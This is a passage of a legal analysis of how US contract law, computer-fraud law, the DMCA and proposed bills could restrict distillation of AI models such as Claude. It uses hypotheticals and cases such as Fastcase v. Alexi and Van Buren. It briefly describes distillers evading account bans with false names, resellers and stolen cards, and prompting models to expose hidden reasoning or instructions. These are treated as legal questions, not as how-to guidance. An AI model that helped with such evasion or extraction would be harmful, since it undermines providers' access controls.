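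## Can a contract forbid what property law leaves free?

A developer with no property right in what a distiller took can still sue a customer for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley ask whether a company can restrict how people use something it gave them but doesn't own. People who think in terms of land tend to say yes, because a landowner doesn't have to let anyone in, while people who think in terms of information tend to say no, because a dictionary's publisher can't forbid readers to use a word they looked up. American courts have ruled both ways.

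Suppose a start-up called Birch opens a Claude account under its own name, pays for two million answers and trains a general chatbot on them. Anthropic would have to show that Birch agreed to the terms and broke them, then persuade a court or an arbitrator that federal copyright law doesn't displace the contract claim. Even then, it might recover very little.

### Agreeing to the terms

Most US courts enforce a website's terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, a standard Henderson and Lemley consider easy to meet. The way a site presents its terms still matters. Courts enforce "clickwrap", where the user has to click to accept. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, doesn't enforce "browsewrap", where a site puts its terms behind a link and treats any visit as consent. Many sites use something in between, a line near the sign-up button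 saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms presented this way against a fitness service's customer, because the sign-up screens didn't make it clear enough that she was agreeing to them.

According to Henderson and Lemley, ChatGPT uses the in-between method, and Claude requires people to accept its terms when they create an account. Birch would have little chance of escaping the terms on this ground, especially because it is a business that bought access for a commercial project.

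The position changes for someone who never signs in. Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, scraped public pages on Facebook and Instagram without logging in. Meta sued for breach of its terms, but a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the claim in January 2024 because the terms didn't cover logged-out scraping. A laboratory that collects Claude's answers from public web pages can make the same argument. But Claude answers only people with accounts, so anyone who wants new answers in bulk has to accept the terms or pay someone who has.

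Anthropic says that several of the laboratories it accuses paid third parties. If a reseller clicked "accept", Anthropic would have to show that the reseller was acting for the laboratory to hold the laboratory to the contract. That seems feasible if the laboratory's staff told the reseller what to ask, and much harder if the laboratory only bought old transcripts. Using a false name would not release a distiller from the contract, because whoever clicked "accept" made the promise.

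### What counts as competing: *Fastcase v. Alexi*

Birch's chatbot competes with Claude on any reading of the terms. A product that helps accountants might not, and the developers don't define "compete." When a contract is still ambiguous after a court has tried all other ways of interpreting it, judges often choose the meaning less favorable to the company that drafted it.

The closest live dispute concerns a data licence. In December 2021, Fastcase, an American legal research company, licensed court opinions to Alexi, a Toronto company that used AI to help write legal memos for lawyers. Alexi could use the data for "internal research purposes", but not for commercial purposes or in any way "competitive with Fastcase". It also promised not to publish or distribute the data.

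ChatGPT came out eleven months later, and Alexi's customers can now ask a chat service legal questions, get immediate answers and open the full text of the cases. Fastcase sued on 26 November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a rival research platform. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) points out that a court would have to apply a 2021 agreement to a technology that few people knew about when the companies signed it.

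LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments, as far as the heavily redacted filings allow. Fastcase says it sold Alexi cheap data for a small service in which Alexi's own researchers wrote each memo. It argues that research by paying customers isn't "internal", even if the software runs on Alexi's servers. Alexi answers that only its own software ever searched the data and that the contract doesn't require a human researcher. It adds that Fastcase always knew Alexi sold memos for profit, so the ban on "commercial purposes" can't cover every paid product, or the licence would have allowed nothing.

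Alexi seems right about "commercial purposes". Fastcase has the stronger argument about competition, because lawyers can now research a question and read the cases on Alexi. Alexi replies that it sells written analysis while Fastcase sells searches of the law itself, and that Fastcase hasn't shown that it lost any subscribers. It also says Fastcase's definition would make almost any legal research service a forbidden competitor. A start-up that built a tax assistant on Claude's answers could make much the same arguments to Anthropic, whose models also answer tax questions.

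Alexi also claims that Fastcase had another motive. The legal software company Clio bought Fastcase's parent, vLex, for about $1 billion in November 2025. Under the licence, anyone who acquired Alexi could buy Fastcase's whole archive "with no restrictions". Alexi says that Clio saw this as a threat to the "data moat" it was paying for, and that Fastcase's founder warned of trouble if Alexi didn't give up the option. Fastcase, Clio and vLex deny this and say that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract. Developers could face the same accusation whenever a customer begins to compete with them and they enforce a contractual ban on doing so.

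Both companies asked Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, to decide the contract dispute without a trial, and he scheduled argument for 8 July 2026. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

The case also resembles distillation because court opinions are in the public domain. Fastcase avoided copyright claims and sued mainly on its contract and on the claim that its arrangement of the opinions is a trade secret. Proskauer asks whether anyone can enforce a ban on AI training when nobody owns the underlying data. The arguments LawSites reports are about what the contract means, so Leon could rule without answering that question.

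### Express pre-emption

Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that duplicate copyright. Lawyers call this express pre-emption because Congress wrote it into the statute. Under the two-part test that judges apply, section 301 displaces a claim if it concerns the kind of material that copyright covers, such as writing or music, and if the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform or display a work.

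Claude's answers probably pass the first part of the test, because judges have generally looked at the type of work and not at whether anyone owns it. If ownership mattered, states could give private control over the material that Congress left free. A developer could still argue that text without a human author isn't the kind of material Congress had in mind.

For the second part, most judges look for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that makes the claim different in kind from copyright infringement. A trade secret claim has one, because the owner must show that someone broke a confidence or used improper means. A contract claim requires proof of a promise, and courts disagree about whether that is always enough.

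*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for the view that a contract can forbid what property law leaves free. ProCD spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database on CD-ROM. It charged businesses more than consumers, and the consumer licence forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg, a graduate student in Wisconsin, bought the consumer version and put the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The Seventh Circuit assumed that nobody owned a copyright in the listings and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds the whole world, whereas under a contract "strangers may do as they please". He wrote that someone who found the CD in the street wouldn't be subject to the licence.

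In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, in New York, reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website where users transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade visitors to copy them for commercial purposes. Songwriters and music publishers owned the copyrights. Genius suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, so it planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up on Google. The court still rejected the contract claim because Genius was in effect trying to control the copying of lyrics, which is a copyright owner's right. The ruling was a short order that doesn't bind later courts. The government's lawyers advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because they doubted that Google had ever agreed to the terms, and the Court declined it in 2023.

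Birch would rely on Genius and argue that training a model requires copying the training data. Anthropic could answer that it lets customers copy, publish and sell Claude's answers and restricts only one use of them. Its best precedent is *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), which is rarely discussed in connection with AI. Altera sold programmable chips, along with software that turned a customer's design into a file for programming them. The licence allowed customers to use the software only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic asked Altera's customers for their files and used them to make cheaper chips that did the same job. The Ninth Circuit let Altera's claims stand because they concerned a right over how the software's output was used, which copyright does not provide.

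The facts of *Altera* are close to distillation. A rival used a product's output to make a substitute for the product, and the court that would hear an appeal in most cases against Birch allowed the claim. But the logic is strange, because Anthropic's clause probably survives Section 301 by forbidding Birch to learn from Claude's answers, which copyright has never forbidden anyone to do. A clause that forbade Birch to copy the answers would look like copyright and might fail.

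### Conflict pre-emption

Under a doctrine called conflict pre-emption, judges can also displace state law that interferes with Congress's aims, even where Section 301 doesn't apply. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), X sued a scraping company for collecting posts from its social network in breach of its terms. Judge Alsup dismissed the case but allowed X to amend its complaint. He wrote that copyright law, not "conflicting, ubiquitous" terms of use, should generally govern the copying of public data (quoted in Law360, *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption*, 2024). X's users own their posts and X has only a non-exclusive licence to them, so X was using its contract to control material that other people owned and might have been happy to share.

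Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* calls this use of conflict pre-emption against a contract claim groundbreaking. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) describes it as arguably a significant departure from the many decisions that looked only for an extra element. If the ruling is right, it affects much more than scraping. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* warns that any contract limiting the use of data that the company doesn't own or exclusively license appears to be at risk. That would include OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on distillation, because both companies give customers whatever rights the companies have in outputs.

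Developers can point out that X's posts were public, whereas nobody sees Claude's answers until a customer asks for them and pays. Anthropic would also not be overriding a third party's wish to share, as X would have overridden its users' wishes. These differences would probably matter to a judge already reluctant to extend Alsup's ruling.

The Supreme Court has never decided how express pre-emption applies to contracts, according to Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage*. Two older cases show how it has treated conflicts between state law and federal patent law. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), it struck down a Florida law that stopped boatbuilders from copying a rival's hull by making a mould directly from it. The method was quick and cheap and saved the copier the cost of design, which is also the complaint about distillation.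 But in *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), it enforced a company's agreement to pay royalties on a keyholder design that the Patent Office had refused to patent, even though anyone else could copy it for free.

Florida's law applied to everyone, while the keyholder agreement applied to one company, so the cases support Easterbrook's distinction between property and promises. Whether a developer's terms are enforceable depends largely on whether they are more like the law or the agreement.

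### Is a promise that everyone makes still a promise?

Defenders of the bans say that a promise binds only the people who make it, so it can't create a property right. *ProCD* adds that restrictions on use let a company charge less to people who want little from a product and more to those who want a lot, and that consumers would pay more if courts refused to enforce the restrictions. Anthropic could say that a $20 subscription would cost more if the price had to cover the harm done by subscribers who build rivals.

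Henderson and Lemley think courts will probably throw out bans on competition, along with many restraints on copying, but they expect "responsible use" terms, such as a ban on spreading disinformation, to do better. A ban on disinformation has little to do with the interests copyright protects, whereas a ban on rivals gives the developer something very like a copyright owner's control of the market. They object that such terms "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They also note that a company's right to refuse to deal with someone doesn't justify every condition it might impose on dealing with them. Some of their doubts rest on competition law, which raises separate issues.

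The economic argument from *ProCD* is weaker here because ProCD offered its product to businesses at a higher price. Anthropic publishes no price at which a rival may train on Claude's answers, though it could sell written permission. The claim that a promise isn't a property right is also weaker when practically everyone who can get the product has had to make the same promise, which seems to be what Alsup meant by "ubiquitous". But a promise doesn't bind people who never made it, so Anthropic's terms work less like a copyright as more of Claude's answers circulate.

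### Where the courts stand

Perkins Coie describes the approach in *ProCD* as dominant among federal appeals courts, which mostly let contract claims go ahead. The courts differ mainly on claims based only on a promise not to copy.

| Appeals court | Leading cases | Contract claims |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh (Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin) | *ProCD* (1996) | Generally survive |
| Fifth (Texas and neighbours) | *Taquino* (1990) | Generally survive |
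| Eleventh (Florida, Georgia, Alabama) | *Lipscher* (2001) | Generally survive |
| Eighth (Minnesota, Missouri and others) | *National Car Rental* (1993) | Survive if they limit use |
| Ninth (California and other western states) | *Altera* (2005) | Survive if they protect something copyright doesn't |
| Sixth (Michigan, Ohio and others) | *Wrench* (2001) | A promise to pay survives; a bare promise not to copy doesn't |
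| Second (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | *Forest Park* (2012), *ML Genius* (2022) | A promise to pay survives; the promise in *ML Genius* didn't |

This favours the developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in the Ninth Circuit and xAI sends disputes to Texas. New York would be a much better forum for a distiller.

Trial judges made two relevant rulings in the past year, and they tend to support different answers. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), Judge Stein in New York confirmed in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, that copyright law displaces unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models. An unjust enrichment claim asks a court to take back a benefit that someone has unfairly kept, and it doesn't require a promise. A developer whose customer has agreed to its terms does have a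 promise to rely on, so it is better placed than Ziff Davis was.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled the other way in Reddit's lawsuit over Anthropic's crawlers. As Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) reports, the judge held that copyright law displaced none of Reddit's claims, which included breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and sent the case back to state court. The ruling decided which court should hear the case and left open whether Anthropic broke Reddit's terms.

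Anthropic had moved the case to federal court by arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. If that argument had won, Anthropic's own ban on distillation would have become easier to attack, because Birch could have made the same argument against it. Reddit's success therefore helps Anthropic restrict how others use the answers it sells, but makes it harder for Anthropic to collect text.

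Neither decision binds other judges, and the law may stay unsettled for a long time because most disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic go to arbitration. An arbitrator could decide the pre-emption question in private, and courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision for legal mistakes.

### Three people and 50,000 answers

Ana, a Claude customer, sends 50,000 programming questions through the API and saves the answers. Her friend Ben posts them on a public website. Clara, who has never had a Claude account, downloads them and uses them to train a coding assistant that she sells in competition with Claude.

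Anthropic can sue Ana because she accepted the terms. She hasn't built a competing product, so Anthropic would have to rely on its ban on helping others to build one. If Ana knew what Clara was planning, she probably broke the contract. If she gave Ben the file so that students could learn from good code, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

Ben promised Anthropic nothing about these answers. Even if he had a Claude account, Anthropic would have to argue that the account's terms covered text he got elsewhere.

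Clara did what Anthropic wants to prevent, but its contract doesn't bind her. A notice in the file probably wouldn't change that. The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), where a publisher had printed a notice in a novel saying that no one could sell it for less than a dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The Court held that the publisher couldn't use copyright to control the price at which a shop with no contract resold the book.

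Clara's position would be much worse if she had asked Ana to collect the answers. State law allows a company to sue an outsider who knows about a contract and deliberately gets someone to break it, which lawyers call inducing breach of contract or tortious interference. Altera used this claim against Clear Logic, which had no licence of its own. The developers' terms are public and well known in the industry, so an AI company would struggle to claim that it didn't know about them. If Clara had paid Ana, Ana might also count as her agent, and Clara would then be a party to the contract herself.

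But if Clara only found the file afterwards, she didn't induce anything. She is like the person who finds the CD in the street. Anthropic can't easily close this gap, because the best answer to the pre-emption argument is that its terms don't bind strangers. If a court extended the ban to Clara, the ban would start to look like the property right that copyright law denies to Anthropic.

### Damages

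Courts award contract damages to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Anthropic would have to prove that customers left for Birch, how many of them would otherwise have stayed, and how much of Birch's appeal came from Claude's answers. A new product's effect on a fast-growing market is hard to prove with the certainty courts require.

The limit on damages in Anthropic's commercial terms makes this worse. If Birch's two million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic could recover no more than the roughly $60,000 Birch paid for them.

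Fraud might remove the limit on damages. New England Country Foods, which supplied barbecue sauce to the Trader Joe's grocery chain, accused its manufacturer of cloning the sauce and offering it to Trader Joe's directly. In 2025, California's Supreme Court held in that case that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but can limit them for a breach that violates no duty outside the contract. Someone who uses a false identity and a stolen card violates a duty outside the contract. Birch only breached its contract, so it could still rely on the limit.

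Developers could instead specify the damages for a breach in their terms. X's terms set them at $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects without permission within a day. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the harm when the parties agreed to it, but not if it works as a punishment.

Large awards are possible. SAS, an American maker of statistics software, sold a cheap learning edition whose licence forbade reverse engineering. World Programming, a British company, bought copies and studied how the program behaved to build software that could run SAS customers' code. A jury awarded SAS $26.4 million, which a North Carolina law on unfair trade practices tripled to about $79 million. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the award in 2017.

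SAS did much worse in Britain, where EU law then entitled anyone with a licence for a program to observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it, whatever the contract said. English judges had already ruled for World Programming on that basis, and in 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce the American award. The same rule does not help a distiller in Europe who uses a model through an API, because it covers people with a right to use a copy of a program, and an API customer never gets a copy.

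### Injunctions and termination

A developer would usually prefer an order that stops the rival's sales, but US courts normally grant an injunction only if money wouldn't repair the harm. The Fourth Circuit refused SAS an injunction because SAS already had its damages. When Fastcase cut off Alexi's daily feed of new court opinions in December 2025, Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore the feed, saying it would lose customers and reputation. Judge Leon applied the same rule and refused, finding the harm "too speculative", according to Proskauer. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) explains that he therefore didn't need to consider which side was likely to win the case.

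Besides an order to stop, Fastcase seeks Alexi's profits and the destruction of the data and model weights that came from the alleged breach, according to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. American courts rarely award a defendant's profits for a broken contract. The demand to destroy weights matters most for distillation, since a student model can't unlearn the answers it was trained on. A court might order Birch to delete its model, but the order would achieve very little if Birch had already released the weights, because thousands of other people could have copies.

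Ending the contract is faster, but a company that does so without good grounds may itself be in breach. Fastcase's licence allowed termination only after 30 days' written notice and a chance to put things right. Alexi says Fastcase's October 2025 letter was too vague because it didn't mention the chat product or the display of cases. Fastcase says it identified the conduct, waited the full 30 days and got only denials. Alexi is now suing Fastcase for stopping the feed.

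ROSS, the start-up that lost to Thomson Reuters over Westlaw's headnotes, is in a similar dispute. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reports that ROSS paid $900,000 in 2017 for a permanent licence to a database of court opinions, plus $50,000 a year for updates. It shut down in January 2021. In June 2026, one of its founders wrote to Clio, which now owns the data, to say that ROSS was restarting and wanted the updates again. Clio refused and went to court in October. Clio says ROSS had stopped paying by mid-2020, which released Clio from the agreement. ROSS says the two sides agreed to a pause, the contract renewed itself through 2029, and Clio never gave it the required notice and 30 days to pay.

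Clio wants only to avoid supplying ROSS with new opinions. It isn't challenging ROSS's rights in those supplied before the shutdown. Anthropic could similarly close Birch's account. Birch would lose access to the next version of Claude but keep its two million answers and the model it trained on them.

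## Computer-access law and government measures against distillation

Anthropic can close Birch's account, but Birch could open another under a different name the same day. The dispute would then involve more than a broken promise. US law punishes some ways of getting into a computer system regardless of what the intruder does afterwards, and much of what the developers allege against Chinese laboratories is conduct of this kind.

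### When breaking the terms becomes hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue. Some courts used to hold that people exceeded their access whenever they used a system for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, Birch's engineers could have committed a federal crime by training a chatbot on answers they had paid for.

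The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he used for his job. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only if they get into parts of a system that are off limits to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. She wrote that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer.

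This is why Sokhansanj concludes that breaking a developer's terms is generally not enough. Birch's account gives access to Claude's answers, and the terms restrict only what Birch does with them afterwards. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether a contract can also set them. That could matter for Anthropic's ban on customers in China, which combines a term of use with technical checks.

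Returning to a service after a ban is much riskier. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, so Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms of use did not by itself violate the Act, but that continuing to access Facebook after the letter did. The users' permission was no longer enough, because Facebook had withdrawn its own permission.

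This suggests that a developer should write to a laboratory it suspects and withdraw permission for every account, present and future. Any account the laboratory opened after that would resemble Power's new IP addresses. The laboratory would also find it harder to rely on a reseller, because a reseller, like Facebook's users, couldn't pass on permission that the developer had withdrawn. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek in February 2026 and counted another 12.1 million exchanges in July. DeepSeek could hardly say that it thought it was welcome, although an accusation isn't quite the same as a letter barring the company from the service.

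Using someone else's credentials can also violate the Act. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who took protected records from a state website. Anyone could visit the site, but the defendants got past its login by entering other people's details. The case is a good parallel for a laboratory that takes over a real customer's account, but a looser one for a laboratory that invents a customer and receives the same answers Anthropic would sell to anybody.

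A developer has another argument if a distiller recovers hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic encrypts these traces, so even a legitimate account holder has no right to read them, and they somewhat resemble the off-limits part of a database in *Van Buren*. The distiller would answer that it only typed requests and read the responses. No court has decided whether prompting a model to reveal hidden information counts as bypassing an access barrier.

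Even a clear violation may bring a company little money in a civil suit. The company has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, and the Act counts costs such as investigating the intrusion and repairing the system, but not revenue lost when customers leave for a rival's model. Facebook won about $80,000 after years of litigation. Criminal charges are a bigger threat, but mainly to people in the United States or in countries that would extradite them, so a researcher in Hangzhou could avoid trial by staying in China.

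### Locks on outputs that nobody owns

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. YouTube creators have used this rule against AI companies that collected their videos for training, and in October 2026 a court ruled against ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in a case over YouTube videos. Besides publishing a robots.txt file, YouTube disguises the addresses of its video files to hinder downloading.

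Developers also put up real barriers, including logins, encrypted reasoning and software that blocks suspicious requests. But the Act covers only barriers that protect copyrighted works. The YouTube creators own the copyright in their videos, but probably nobody owns the copyright in a reasoning trace that Claude wrote, so the Act probably doesn't prohibit a distiller from defeating the encryption. Even if the customer owned the copyright in the answer, the developer would be no better off, because the Act forbids bypassing a barrier without the copyright owner's authority, and the owner would be the customer.

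Developers could try two arguments to get around this. Extracting hidden instructions written by Anthropic's staff might qualify, because those instructions are a human text. A developer could also argue that its barriers protect the software that runs the model. The best precedent is *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically and evaded the game's bot detector. The Ninth Circuit held that evading the detector violated the Act because the detector controlled access to the game's live images and sounds, even though the players hadn't infringed Blizzard's copyright. But Blizzard's artists had made those scenes, whereas a Claude customer sees text that the model wrote and never sees the software.

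### Fraud

Lying to get an account may also be wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. A laboratory can't easily defend itself by arguing that it paid full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor that had lied to win painting contracts in Philadelphia, even assuming the customer got the work it paid for.

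Prosecutors would still have to show that the laboratory obtained property. The Court ruled in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of information they need for an economic decision doesn't meet that requirement. A developer that complains only that it would have refused the sale had it known the buyer's identity comes close to the argument the Court rejected. It would have a stronger argument if it pointed to the computing time it supplied or, for hidden reasoning, to confidential business information, which the Court has treated as property since 1987.

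Using a stolen payment card to buy Claude's answers raises none of these difficulties, because using a stolen card is a crime against the cardholder and the bank whatever the thief buys.

### The White House memorandum

The US government has begun to treat distillation as a problem in itself. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum alleges that foreign entities, mostly based in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems." It commits the administration to warn American companies about the distillers' tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

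The memorandum imposes no penalties. IAPS, which wants stronger action, complained that the memorandum names no legal powers and has no enforcement plan. IAPS also wanted chip export decisions to take distillation into account, since distillers need chips to train models on the outputs they collect. Kratsios supports legitimate distillation, which Sokhansanj quotes him as calling a "vital part" of the open-model ecosystem.

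The day after the release, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

### What the Model Theft Act would punish

A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would go much further. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers "closed-source" models whose owner is American, keeps the weights private and sells access on its own terms. It would therefore not restrict training on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is downloadable, or distilling a French or Chinese company's closed model.

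The bill's term for forbidden distillation is a "model extraction attack". It means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to copy, train or improve another model, by querying it in a way that does any one of these:

1. gets round access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions, including contractual ones
2. uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
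3. breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model

Any one of the three is enough, so the third alone would cover an honest, paying customer who breaks the terms. The bill names two "countries of concern", China and Russia, but it would apply to any foreign person or organisation that carries out such an attack, wherever it is based. It would not apply to Americans, and Birch is American in the table below.

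| Conduct | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | H.R. 8283 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Birch pays under its own name and trains a rival to Claude | Probably no violation | Not covered, because Birch is American |
| A British start-up does the same | Probably no violation | Covered |
| The British start-up returns under a false name after a ban | Probably a violation | Covered |
| A Londoner trains a model on Claude's answers from a public website | No violation | Probably not covered, because she queried nothing |
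| xAI distils OpenAI's models | Depends on how it got access | Not covered, because xAI is American |

Distillers rarely disclose what they are doing, so the bill would let officials infer it from the circumstances. It lists the volume, pattern and timing of queries, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. These are sensible indicators, and Anthropic used most of them as evidence against MiniMax. But a university researcher who sends ten thousand similar programming questions would also match the first two.

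The bill would give officials 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks and who had sold the accounts used in them. It would exempt services that only hide a user's location so that people can speak freely online. The government would publish the attackers' names and update its report to Congress every year for three years. A committee of federal agencies would then vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. American companies need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on that list.

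The President could also freeze an attacker's US property and ban Americans from dealing with it, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. People who wilfully violate these sanctions face up to twenty years in prison. The sanctions could apply to anyone named in the first assessment. In the bill as Huizenga introduced it, however, the vote on the Entity List seems to cover only attackers identified after that assessment is complete, so a laboratory that stopped its attacks in time could stay off the list.

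The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. It also moved most of the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department. Supporters' main argument for the bill concerns chips. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, describes distillation as a loophole that lets China avoid export controls by copying closed American models instead of training its own.

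### The Senate's stricter version

Senator Bill Hagerty introduced a companion bill on 5 August with another Republican, Tim Scott, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has almost the same definition of an attack as the House bill but quite different penalties.

| | House bill as introduced | BLADE Act |
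|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Agencies vote on attackers identified after the first assessment | Commerce must add every attacker it identifies |
| Freezing property | The President may do it | The President must do it |
| Waiver | Not needed | Allowed if the President certifies that it is in the national interest |
| Who counts as American | Not defined | Citizens, permanent residents, companies organised in the US, and anyone located there |

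The BLADE Act would require these measures in some cases, although *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) says only that it would "authorize" them. If the Commerce Department found that the British start-up had trained a rival on Claude's answers, it would have to blacklist the company, and the President would have to freeze its American assets or justify a waiver to Congress. Commerce might avoid this by not looking for such start-ups, but then officials would be quietly deciding which foreign companies the law applied to.

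*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the Senate bill, gives a good argument for the House's approach. Sanctions are meant to get laboratories to stop, so the President needs to be able to delay sanctions or offer to drop them in return for a commitment. Mandatory sanctions remove that option. The BLADE Act's waiver partly restores it, but each use requires a report to Congress.

### Sharing information among rivals

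A distiller that one company bans can move to another, so the developers want to warn each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Competitors who share information can end up fixing prices or agreeing on which customers to serve.

If Anthropic tells OpenAI that five hundred accounts share a stolen card, both can close them, and this seems unlikely to harm honest customers. But if the companies then agree not to sell to a particular French start-up, they have organised a boycott. Just Security argues that courts would probably allow the first kind of sharing, but only after examining each case, and company lawyers tend to avoid that risk. It recommends that the antitrust agencies publish guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information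 about cyberattacks, and that Congress write an exemption into statute, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. The 2015 exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. The bill would let companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

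One of its House sponsors, Bob Latta, had offered an antitrust exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith solely for AI security. It would also protect joint strategies to reduce risks by delaying activities, a much bigger step for competitors than sharing lists of fake accounts. Sokhansanj, who opposes new property rights for the developers, supports a targeted exemption for information sharing.

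A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks, distinguish them from ordinary sharing among open models, and write voluntary standards for defence, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). It concerns distillers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, so it would not apply to the British start-up. Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, thinks China deliberately stays six to twelve months behind and that "for 5 to 10% of the spend, they can just distill and steal". He expects China to overtake the United States once American investors run out of money. He offered no source for the percentage, and the strategy would be risky, because a country that relied on copying might not know how to lead.

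### A property right by the back door?

Sokhansanj's main objection is that if the state treats distillation as theft, developers will gain a property right in their models' outputs without any legislature openly deciding to grant it. He worries that a definition written for Chinese laboratories would spread to private lawsuits between American companies.

The bills' wording gives him some support. Under either bill, someone who holds contractual rights to restrict access to a model counts as its "owner", even without any intellectual property. What counts as an attack also depends on the developer's terms, which most providers can rewrite on their own. If Anthropic banned the training of summarisers tomorrow, a foreign company that trained one on Claude's answers could become a target for sanctions without any vote in Congress. Those sanctions could shut a British company out of the American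 economy for the same breach that would let Anthropic recover at most about $60,000 from Birch.

Supporters can answer that neither bill lets a developer sue anyone. The government decides whom to punish, Americans are exempt, and anyone who follows the terms is safe. These limits make the bills much narrower than a property right, but the objection about who writes the rule remains.

IAPS proposes going further in the direction Sokhansanj fears. Its amendment would automatically treat attackers as having taken part in significant trade secret theft, so that the President could also use a 2022 sanctions law written for such theft. Courts haven't decided whether distillation takes any trade secret, and the amendment would allow these sanctions without such a ruling.

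Maldonado wants Congress to pass the House bill without its reliance on terms of use. Under her version, an attack would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. This seems the best of the proposed changes. It would still cover the conduct that Anthropic alleges against DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and it would leave Anthropic to pursue any claim against the British start-up itself.

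### Evidence, research and open models

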